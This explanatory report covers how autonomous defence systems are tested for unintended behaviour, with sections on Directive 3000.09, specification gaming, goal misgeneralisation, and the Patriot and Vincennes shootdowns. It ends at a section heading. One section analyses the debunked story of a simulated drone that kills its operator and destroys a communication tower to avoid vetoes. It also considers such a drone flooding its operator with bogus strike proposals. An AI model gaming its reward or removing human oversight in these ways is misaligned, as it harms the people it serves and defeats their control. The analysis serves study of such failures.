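# Unintended Behaviour in Fielded Autonomous Systems and How Defence Test Programmes Manage It

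## What unintended behaviour is and how defence systems are tested

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had not broken down, but US crash investigators found that its software made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

An autonomous system is a machine that performs a task by choosing its own actions, without continuous human control. Unintended behaviour is any action it takes that its designers and users did not intend, whether or not a component broke. Defence test programmes check for unintended behaviour before a system enters service and are supposed to keep checking afterwards.

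Unintended behaviour has four main sources, which a hypothetical driverless army supply truck, ordered to follow the vehicle in front, can illustrate. First, a component may break. If a wheel sensor sticks at zero, the controller computes that the truck is standing still, and the truck accelerates into the vehicle ahead. Second, the specification may be wrong or incomplete. A specification states what a system should do, and it can take the form of written requirements, training data, instructions or a numerical reward. If engineers specified that the truck should stay 20 metres behind its leader but didn't cover a leader that skids off the road, the truck will follow it into the ditch. Third, the truck may meet a situation that nobody foresaw, such as a flood that looks like smooth tarmac on its cameras. Fourth, interaction with other machines or with people may cause problems. Two trucks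 that each give way to the other at a junction will wait indefinitely, although both are following their rules correctly. Engineers call such behaviour emergent because no single system shows it alone.

Real cases often have more than one source. The Tempe car had a gap in its specification, and its human supervisor was looking at a phone. It is still useful to separate the sources, because each has to be looked for in a different way. Endurance trials will find a sensor that sticks but not a missing requirement, since the truck in the ditch did exactly what its requirements called for. Enemies also try to cause unintended behaviour in military systems by jamming them, using decoys or feeding false data to their sensors.

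### Automatic, semi-autonomous and autonomous

An automatic system, such as a thermostat, gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger. An autonomous system is one to which people delegate a task and leave it to work out how to do it. The governing US text for weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes them by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An example is a missile that homes in on the aircraft chosen by the pilot who fired it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.

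Under the department's definition, an operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target group, but one who sets a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has not. A weapon that then finds such a tank on its own is autonomous. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means that a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. They still count as autonomous because they can fire without anyone's approval.

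A weapon can fall into more than one category if it has modes with different degrees of autonomy. Paul Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, gives the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defence system as examples. People outside the department use the terms more loosely. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

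Practice may be shifting too. The Pentagon revised US targeting doctrine in April 2026, and Bloomberg reporters who reviewed it say it envisions future systems in which AI initiates an action and a human monitors it (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV). A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

### Hand-written rules and learned components

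Artificial intelligence is one way to build autonomy. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that the distinction between the two affects how engineers test. They judge an AI component mainly by measures of performance, such as the share of obstacles it detects. They judge the whole system by measures of effectiveness in its mission, such as whether supplies arrive, which a good component score does not guarantee.

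In a rule-based system, programmers write rules such as "brake if an obstacle lies within 30 metres". An engineer can read that rule and predict what it will do. In machine learning, programmers instead supply examples, perhaps 100,000 labelled photographs of roads, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels. The model has no written rule about floodwater, for example, that an engineer could check. The Department of Defense guidebook lists "black box" components among the main difficulties of testing autonomy, because their performance in untested scenarios is unknown.

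Readable rules are of limited help because even a simple system can face too many combinations of inputs to test them all. A system with only 30 yes-or-no inputs can face 2^30 combinations, about 1.07 billion, and testing one per second would take 34 years. Real systems take continuous readings from many sensors, and their next action often depends on the order of earlier events.

### From requirements to use

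Pentagon policy brings testers in at the start of a defence system's life, when its requirements are set, to check that the key technical requirements are measurable, testable and achievable. According to the guidebook, testers' part in this work has often been minimal for traditional systems, but early involvement is much more important for autonomous ones because engineers have to design in the means of testing them. The guidebook also says that the requirements testers receive for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, and sometimes subjective or impossible to test.

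Engineers then run the design in simulation, where they can test a thousand journeys at little expense and crashes injure nobody. Simulations can be wrong, so the department requires checks on every model that supports a decision. Officials must also accredit each model for a specific intended use, so accreditation for dry roads does not cover mud.

The manufacturer tests its own product in what the Pentagon calls contractor testing. In developmental testing, engineers, many of them from independent government teams, look for faults and measure performance while the design can still change. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers, sailors or aircrew use the system under realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it is fit for service. For autonomous weapons, those conditions include an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures.

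Testing continues once the system is in use. Under the directive, programmes collect data after the initial operational test and check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. If a software update gives the truck a new operating state, such as a night-convoy mode, testers must examine how it behaves in that state. If the update changes how the truck switches between states, they may have to repeat the operational test on the whole system. The organisation that owns the system must also watch for changes in the system's surroundings that would call for more testing. Before fielding, testers must show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in service.

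Programmes may not do all this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, out of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The auditors also compared the projects with a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is non-binding guidance.

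Traditionally, each of these stages began only after the previous one had finished. The department now wants them to overlap and testing to be continuous, because developers of software-heavy systems release changes far more often than builders of ships or aircraft used to.

Engineers verify and validate a system at every stage. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification serves the real purpose. Suppose the specification requires the truck to stop within 30 metres of detecting any object taller than half a metre. Engineers place crates, barrels and dummies in its path 500 times, and it stops in time every time, so it passes verification. Soldiers then take it along a track through tall grass, where it halts at every clump and leaves the convoy stationary in the open. The truck meets its requirement at each halt, but it fails validation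 because the soldiers needed their supplies, and more tests with crates would not have exposed this problem.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense first issued *DoDD 3000.09*, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The policy aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It sets standards for design and testing, and requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It covers only weapons, so an unarmed surveillance drone falls outside it, although the guidebook recommends the same testing principles for every autonomous system.

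Failure is defined broadly here as any inability of the system "to perform as intended or designed", so a system that does only one of these has failed. The truck in the grass performed as designed but not as intended. A weapon with a defect of that kind would count as having failed even though every part of it worked. The department's list of possible causes includes malfunctions, coding errors, faulty interaction between people and machines, enemy decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so the definition covers all four sources of unintended behaviour.

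An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) quoted at the time, applied to force "resulting in damage". The 2023 definition drops that condition so, as written, it appears to cover a shot at the wrong aircraft that misses.

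Many failures involve no unintended engagement, for example when an interceptor does nothing while a missile comes in. The department takes care not to encourage such inaction. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

The 2012 directive called for measures, chiefly testing and training, to "ensure" that these weapons function as anticipated. The 2023 update requires the measures to "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapons will do so. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls this a softer requirement. According to Inside Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the update, told reporters that the new directive was "not a major policy change".

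The text gives each of them some support. The section on testing still uses "ensure" to state the aim of testing. But the general policy no longer requires a guarantee, and the Department of Defense directive does not define "sufficient" numerically. Officials are to judge what is sufficient against the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and the under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The newer wording fits what testing can deliver, because a finite set of trials can raise confidence in a weapon but cannot ensure how it will act against an enemy who is still inventing countermeasures.

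The directive's 2023 wording may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the secretary in a letter what would offset the risks if a revision compressed testing or sped up fielding. No reissued text appears to have become public by early December 2026.

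### The Air Force study of 2020

The US Air Force asked its Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of scientists and engineers, to study unintended behaviour in autonomous systems. The terms of reference for the study, *Understanding and Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (2019), cite self-driving cars and airport luggage handling as civilian fields where autonomous systems had already gone wrong. According to the same document, the problem gets worse as a system takes in more inputs and adapts in more ways, because it becomes in effect a "near infinite state" system whose range of actual behaviour "can be unknowable". The range of intended behaviour may also be imprecise. Verification depends on comparing what a system might do with what it should do, but testers of such a system can neither list all its possible behaviours nor consult an exact statement of the intended ones.

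The Air Force asked the board to survey past military and commercial cases, sort unintended behaviours into classes, and trace each class to its origins in software design, operating environment or use. The board was also to establish how far the level of autonomy made a difference. The Air Force wanted a review of methods for estimating logic errors in software with too many states to enumerate, and an evaluation of software designs that make such errors easier to detect. It also wanted protective methods that go beyond "simple run-time limiters", which are monitors that override a controller when it approaches a safety limit. The board was to recommend promising areas of research and evaluate how well the resulting improvements would withstand an adversary's countermeasures. The study was due to end with a briefing in July 2020 and a report that December. When the study began, the Air Force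 rated the existing ability to prevent unintended behaviour as limited.

An army can test an autonomous truck only on some roads, in some weather and behind some drivers, and will then send it down other roads. What evidence would justify expecting a system to act as intended in untested conditions?

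## Why a system can satisfy its specification and still act wrongly

A system can meet its specification and still act wrongly, as the truck in the tall grass did. Chance (2023) points out that it is hard to specify clearly how an autonomous system should behave. Even if the specification is right in every training run, the system can learn a goal its designers did not intend, and nobody may notice until conditions change.

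### True and proxy objectives

The true objective is what the designers want, for example that supplies reach the soldiers intact and nobody gets hurt on the way. A computer cannot measure this directly, so engineers give the system a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in. For the driverless supply truck, it might be the number of minutes saved on each delivery. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a numerical reward, then adjusts the truck's behaviour to raise that number, without taking into account anything else the designers care about.

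Suppose the truck can make a delivery in three ways. Keeping to the assigned road saves 5 minutes. A shorter road saves 8 minutes and is just as safe. Taking the shorter road without slowing down for soldiers on foot saves 10 minutes. A weak training procedure that tries only the two safe options settles on the shorter road, and the designers are satisfied. A stronger procedure also tries the reckless option and settles on that, because it scores best. The reward has the same defect in both cases, but the weak procedure never tries the option that exposes it.

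Stronger optimisation widens the gap between the chosen option's score and its true value, even when no option is dangerous. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, where the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of the winning option's score is error. The best of 10 options scores about 2.2, of which 1.1 is error, while the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6, of which 2.3 is error. Searching a hundred times as many options roughly doubles the gap.

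The true value has doubled too, so under these assumptions the wider search was worthwhile. The outcome is worse if a few errors are huge. For example, a reward that leaves out pedestrians may give a reckless route an excellent score. A wider search is more likely to find such a route, and the true value can then fall while the score rises. Good results from a weak optimiser are therefore poor evidence that a proxy will remain reliable under a strong one.

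Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a system scores well on the proxy objective but fails its purpose. *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (Wojton and Porter, 2020) illustrates what an ill-defined goal can produce with a Tetris-playing program that paused the game. Wojton and Porter work at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and the board had invited them to brief its study of unintended behaviour.

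### The drone that attacks its operator

The best-known military example of specification gaming is fictional. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* quotes the society's account of the talk. In that account, the drone earned points for destroying sites and killed its human operator because the operator sometimes refused permission. When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

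No such simulation took place. Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run one. The War Zone questioned how much headquarters would know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida, but Hamilton himself withdrew the claim. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators in a simulation* (2023) had no details of where the thought experiment came from.

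The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone has behaved. Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes 30% of the strikes, which then earn nothing. The drone can expect 10 × 10 × 0.7 = 70 points with the veto in place and 100 without it.

Removing the veto is worth 30 points. In general, with *N* targets at *p* points each and a share *v* of strikes vetoed, removing the veto is worth *N* × *p* × *v*. The incentive to remove the operator is therefore strongest when the operator objects most often, which is also when supervision matters most.

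A penalty for killing the operator works only if it is larger than the 30 points the drone gains by doing so. With a penalty of 20, the drone ends up with 80, which is still more than the 70 it would score otherwise. With a penalty of 50, it ends up with 50 and does better by not attacking. But destroying the tower carries no penalty and still scores 100. If the trainers penalise that too, the drone can fly behind a ridge that blocks the radio signal, or fire before the operator has time to answer. Each penalty rules out one method, but the drone can still gain the 30 points by any method the trainers have not thought of.

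The trainers could instead reduce the gain itself by awarding points for vetoed strikes.

| Points for a vetoed strike | Expected score with the veto | Expected score without the veto | Gain from removing the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 5 | 85 | 100 | 15 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If a vetoed strike scores as much as a completed one, the drone gains nothing by silencing the operator. But it also gains nothing by staying in contact with the operator, so a trivial advantage, such as saving fuel by flying out of radio range, could lead it to break contact.

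The new rule also rewards the drone for proposing strikes that the operator will veto. Suppose the reward deducts 2 points for the fuel and risk of reaching a real missile site. A completed strike then earns 8 points, while proposing to bomb a nearby school bus earns 10 as soon as the operator refuses. A drone trained this way could flood its operator with outrageous proposals. The trainers could award points only for vetoed strikes on genuine targets, but someone would then have to judge which targets are genuine, which was the operator's job.

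The War Zone asked why the drone would only lose points for attacking its own side, when programmers could have made such an attack impossible. Points gained elsewhere can outweigh a penalty but not a block. Another safeguard would be a weapon that cannot fire unless the operator approves each shot. Killing the operator would then cut the drone's score from 70 to zero, because nobody could approve its shots. The incentive in Hamilton's story exists only if the drone may fire whenever it receives no refusal. But if approval is compulsory, the reward favours anything that gets approval, including a display that makes a doubtful target look like a missile launcher.

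War on the Rocks' *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* describes the story as an alignment problem, in which a system does what people asked for but not what they meant. The article also suggests that a drone finding its own way round mission limits could be progress, although designers would have to deal with any attack on friendly personnel. Wojton and Porter likewise note that not all unexpected behaviour is bad, citing a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. But an operator's veto is part of the mission, so getting round it cannot count as success.

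### Many goals fit the same training record

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is perfect. Suppose that in thousands of simulated missions a drone attacks only what its operator allows, and the reward scores every mission correctly. The drone may have learned to strike only the targets that the operator approves, or it may have learned to strike every target unless it receives a refusal. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as the radio works and the operator always answers. If an enemy jams the radio, a drone that needs approval holds its fire, but one that stops only when refused attacks every target it finds.

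A drone that attacks in these conditions shows goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Philosophers call the underlying problem underdetermination, where the evidence fits several hypotheses and cannot show which is true.

Many different rules can fit the same training record. Suppose a system reads five yes-or-no inputs and then either acts or waits. It can face 2^5 = 32 situations, and a complete rule specifies which to do in each. If the system behaves correctly in 20 situations during training and the other 12 remain untried, 2^12 = 4,096 rules fit its record, but only one of them is right in all 32 situations. Repeating the 20 familiar situations a million times would not eliminate any of the wrong rules, whereas observing the system in one new situation would eliminate half of the 4,096.

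Training tends to favour those of these rules that are simple for the model to represent. This often helps, but the simplest rule may not be the intended one. If every lead vehicle in training was a green army lorry, the supply truck may learn to follow the colour, because colour is easier to detect than a unit marking. It could then follow a green civilian lorry out of the convoy while keeping the correct distance.

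The truck's mistake differs from ordinary incompetence. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier whose training pictures of cats show only house cats and tigers. It will probably be bad at recognising cougars, which the paper says is neither a design error nor a bug in the code. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Distribution shift also causes the truck's mistake, but the truck still steers, brakes and keeps its distance as well as ever while driving to the wrong place.

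Goal misgeneralisation is also harder to find than a bad reward. Engineers can often spot a bad reward by reading it, or by watching the runs that scored highest. Neither check helps when the reward scored every training run correctly. Engineers then have to guess which goals would produce the same behaviour in training, and create situations in which those goals lead to different actions. For the truck, they could put a green civilian lorry into the convoy exercise.

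### Requirements written in words

Engineers who write requirements in words have similar trouble. If a requirement is too broad, unwanted behaviour can satisfy it. A truck that must "keep clear of people" can comply by never leaving its depot, much as a system that games its reward scores well without doing its job. A requirement can also be too narrow, covering only the cases its author had in mind. "Stop for pedestrians at marked crossings" does not cover people who cross elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did.

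Requirements can also be inconsistent. Suppose the truck must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead and must also keep civilian cars out of the convoy. In slow traffic, other drivers are likely to pull into a 20-metre gap, and the truck can keep them out only by closing it, so it has to break one of the requirements. Unless the specification ranks the two, a programmer or a training procedure will determine which one the truck breaks, perhaps without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

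Other requirements are clear but impossible to test fully, especially those of the form "the system must never do this". Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, explain why autonomy creates more of them. Officials who certify a rifle's safety check that it will not explode in the soldier's face and that it fires only where the soldier aims it. They do not check that nobody will ever fire it at friendly troops, because armies manage that risk by screening and training soldiers. When a machine makes the soldier's decisions, its designers have to build in the restraint that screening and training used to supply.

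Testers can show that a marksman can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by watching the marksman do it, but they cannot show by trials that a machine will never shoot a civilian. Tate and Sparrow therefore ask for reasonable confidence rather than proof. They would call a system dependable to the extent that people have tried as hard as possible to prove it undependable and failed.

Sometimes designers know about an unwanted behaviour and accept it. Sparrow and colleagues discuss two accidents in which Tesla cars on autopilot ran into stationary fire engines. Radar in a moving car gives many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers had the system ignore such signals and left it to the driver to avoid real obstacles. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that these cars, and the Uber car in Tempe, "likely behaved as intended". Their reading of the accidents was provisional, because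 they wrote in June 2018, before the investigations were complete. Even so, with a given sensor, a setting that misses fewer real obstacles will also cause more needless stops, and rewording the requirement will not remove this trade-off.

### Perception, goal and procedure

When a vehicle leaves the road, an observer cannot tell from its movements whether it misread its surroundings, had the wrong goal or chose a bad manoeuvre. Testers need to know, because each cause would lead to different failures elsewhere. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), an IDA proposal for testing such systems, therefore divides a system's decisions into three kinds: setting a goal ("I should avoid hitting pedestrians"), defining the current situation ("that is a pedestrian") and selecting the next procedure ("brake"). It bases this division on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 theory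 of problem-solving.

A machine may make only some of these decisions. A mine-clearing robot, for example, could choose its own path and identify the mines while a person decides whether to remove them. Porter and colleagues add that in most machine learning, the designers choose the goal and the system learns only which procedures serve it. Hamilton's imaginary drone could therefore attack its operator without having any goal about the operator, because attacking was the procedure that earned the most points.

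Wojton and Porter illustrate the scheme with a vehicle approaching the edge of a road. Its goal is to stay on the road. Its laser sensor detects no sharp rise in the ground, so it selects the procedure "straight ahead". Suppose testers know none of this and see only that the vehicle always turns away from the edge of their test track. The track is dark tarmac with a pale kerb 15 centimetres high. The vehicle may be reacting to the contrast between dark and pale or to the height of the kerb, and 500 successful runs along that kerb would fit both explanations.

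A vehicle may turn away from the edge of a road because it reacts to contrast or because it reacts to height, and the two explanations predict different behaviour on other roads. Where dark tarmac meets pale sand at the same level, a vehicle that reacts to contrast will turn away, but one that reacts to height will drive off into the desert. Where a grey kerb borders a grey road, the vehicle that reacts to height will turn away and the one that reacts to contrast will hit the kerb.

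Testing more ordinary kerbs might not show whether the vehicle reacts to height or contrast. If taller kerbs also tend to be paler, successful turns will appear to depend on contrast even if the vehicle reacts only to height. Wojton and Porter therefore want testers to make sure that the factor they vary causes the behaviour and is not just correlated with it. They also recommend scenarios that could disprove the testers' explanation. Testing the vehicle on a flat strip of pale paint and a kerb the same colour as the road would do both.

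The testers are building a decision model, a tested account of which inputs cause a system to choose one action over another. They still have to validate the model against simulated and live behaviour. If it matches, they can predict what the vehicle will do at road edges they have never tried.

### Why a black box blocks inference

Testers of conventional equipment also predict its performance in conditions they have not tried. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a car tyre, which nobody can test on every combination of surface, temperature, moisture and bend. But engineers understand the physics well enough to know which factors matter and how they interact, so they can test a few well-chosen combinations and estimate the results in between. This works when there are not too many important factors and performance changes smoothly between the tested points, or when engineers know in advance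 where it will change abruptly.

Testers of a black-box system see only its inputs and outputs, so they cannot check these conditions. A learned component that steers a vehicle away from road edges at 20% contrast and at 80% is not guaranteed to do so at 50%. Contrast may also be the wrong thing to measure, in which case even a complete set of contrast tests would reveal little about how the vehicle would behave on another road.

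A common way of looking for hazards also fails on a black box. Engineers normally imagine a disastrous outcome, identify the system state it would require, and work backwards to the conditions that could produce that state. According to Tate and Sparrow, it is generally impossible to work out which inputs would make a deep neural network produce a particular output. Engineers may therefore be unable to trace causes back past the learned component.

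Diagnosis also becomes difficult. Sparrow and colleagues discuss an autonomous car that has to decide how to brake. Its internal picture of the world may be accurate in every detail but leave out the temperature, so the car has no warning of ice. They call such a picture incomplete rather than incorrect. A tester sees only that the car stops too late, which faulty perception or a bad choice of action could also explain. More training might help with those faults, but it would not supply the missing temperature reading, for which the car may need another sensor.

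Porter and colleagues contrast such systems with the pressure-activated landmine, which counts as autonomous under their definition because it decides without an operator that a target is present. Engineers know exactly what sets the mine off, so they can predict how it will respond to many vehicles they have never tested it with. The lack of an explanation, rather than autonomy itself, therefore prevents testers from inferring how a system will behave in untested cases. Porter and colleagues also report that companies' proprietary concerns made several systems black boxes to testers who could otherwise have understood them.

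If testers draw 1,000 road edges at random from the roads a vehicle will use, and it handles 990 correctly, they can reasonably expect similar results on other edges drawn from the same roads, even if they don't know how the system works internally. Wojton and Porter therefore go slightly too far when they write, "We cannot generalize behavior from black boxes." But the testers cannot extend their result to a different country, or to an enemy who paints false edges. Military systems face both problems, and Sparrow and colleagues warn that for autonomous systems the relevant mix of conditions is likely to be unknown even without an enemy.

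### Emergent behaviour and design error

Testers can understand every machine in a group and still fail to predict the group's emergent behaviour. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a conversation over a satellite link, where each speaker hears the other after a delay. Both pause, both take the silence as a cue to speak, and both stop again when the other's voice arrives. This happens even though the speakers are following normal habits of conversation and the link is working as designed.

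Porter and colleagues note that emergent behaviour can be expected or unexpected, and desirable or undesirable. Good teamwork, for example, is emergent, and testers have to confirm that it occurs as well as look for harmful interactions.

Wojton and Porter caution that not all unintended behaviour is emergent, and distinguish strong emergence, weak emergence and bad design choices. In the usual philosophical sense, weakly emergent behaviour follows from the parts and their interactions, so a good enough simulation would reveal it, whereas strongly emergent behaviour could not be derived from the parts even in principle. Weak emergence is enough to explain traffic jams and crossed conversations, so testers can hope to find them in simulation.

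Testers can often separate emergence from plain design error by removing the interaction. A truck that halts at every clump of tall grass will do so even with no other vehicles around, so its fault is a design error. If twenty trucks with the same software all halt in the same field, they share that design error. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes, and may fail simultaneously across a whole force. Engineers can fix such a failure by correcting the software each truck runs, even though it may look like collective behaviour.

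The two trucks that give way to each other forever are a borderline case. Their deadlock is emergent, but an engineer could have predicted it by applying the same rule to both trucks. The designers were therefore also at fault for not specifying which truck should go first.

Larger groups are harder to predict. Wojton and Porter warn that a model valid at one level, such as the individual soldier, may not support conclusions about a squad or a platoon. Similarly, an accurate model of how one truck makes decisions does not establish what a convoy of twenty will do at a busy junction.

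## Accident reports from automated systems in service

Accident inquiries show how faulty parts, poorly written specifications and overloaded crews combine in real use. Investigators work from recordings, wreckage and witness accounts, and can sometimes reconstruct a machine's decisions second by second. People were supervising the machine in most of the cases below, so the inquiries also show how much protection human supervision gives.

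### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US surface-to-air missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to intercept ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

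Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies one of the dead as Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that in a third incident a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

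The other two dead were the crew of a Royal Air Force Tornado, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into their deaths. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a system that sends a radio signal to an aircraft, whose equipment automatically answers with a code. The programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide.

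Late on 22 March 2003, a Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, its flight profile met the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a Patriot battery, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight towards them. The jet did not reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and fired at the jet.

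The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had complied with its rules of engagement. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or on recognising false alarms. The inquiry board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

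The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The board found no firm evidence that the equipment had answered any challenge during the mission. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew about the failure.

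Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. If the power failure had disabled both modes, however, the codes would not have prevented this accident.

The battery also had no direct link to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew used a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, but the term does not mean that the machine was choosing its own targets. The board considered that with a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

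Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told parliament that no single cause was to blame. The RAF's senior commander recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and changing the Tornado so that its cockpit warning would come on for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the ministry was carrying out these recommendations. But the US owned the Patriot software, and the British board could only ask liaison officers to follow up any US action on it.

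The board thought the missile criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A missile of an unexpected type might not meet tighter criteria, but in Iraq friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board compared the nine missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile.

At that ratio, even a good classifier gives mostly false alarms. Suppose the software recognises all nine missiles and mistakes only one flight in 1,000 for a missile. Of its 50 alarms, 41 (82%) would be false, and a crew trained to trust every alarm would usually fire on friendly aircraft. Patriot's record was far better. But with some 60 Patriot units in the theatre, the board estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

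The Defense Science Board task force found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that air defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but not to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The task force wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

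### USS Vincennes, 1988

The crew of the USS Vincennes appear to have misread correct data from their ship's combat system, so more operator control would not have helped. The Vincennes was a US Navy cruiser with the Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and missiles. On 3 July 1988 it was pursuing Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. According to ADST, an organisation that collects the recollections of US diplomats, the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack. The airliner did not answer several radio challenges, and the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

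Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first official account. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, contradicted it on almost every point that had made the aircraft look hostile, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows:

| | First official account | Fogarty's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
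| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside its usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Fogarty also found that the airliner had been transmitting on the civilian identification channel and not, as officials had believed, on the military one.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, which drew on leaked results of the inquiry, reported that sailors under the pressure of combat had misread the radar data and given faulty information to their captain, Will Rogers, who ordered the launch. The secretary of defense approved the findings of Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) with later reviewers' modifications. A covering memorandum called for withdrawing an administrative censure.

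Trained sailors on the Vincennes believed that a climbing aircraft was diving. A combat system that allows its crew to make that mistake under pressure may have a poor display even if its radar is perfect, so blaming only the crew is too simple. Under Directive 3000.09's broad definition of failure, the ship and its crew failed as one system, regardless of who misread the screen.

Wojton and Porter cite the Patriot shootdowns, the Vincennes incident and the Tempe crash as evidence that operator supervision "isn't a panacea". But the supervisors failed in different ways. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification from the computer, while the Vincennes crew made a wrong classification themselves. Telling crews to trust the machine less would address the Patriot error but might make the Vincennes error more likely.

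### The South African gun, 2007

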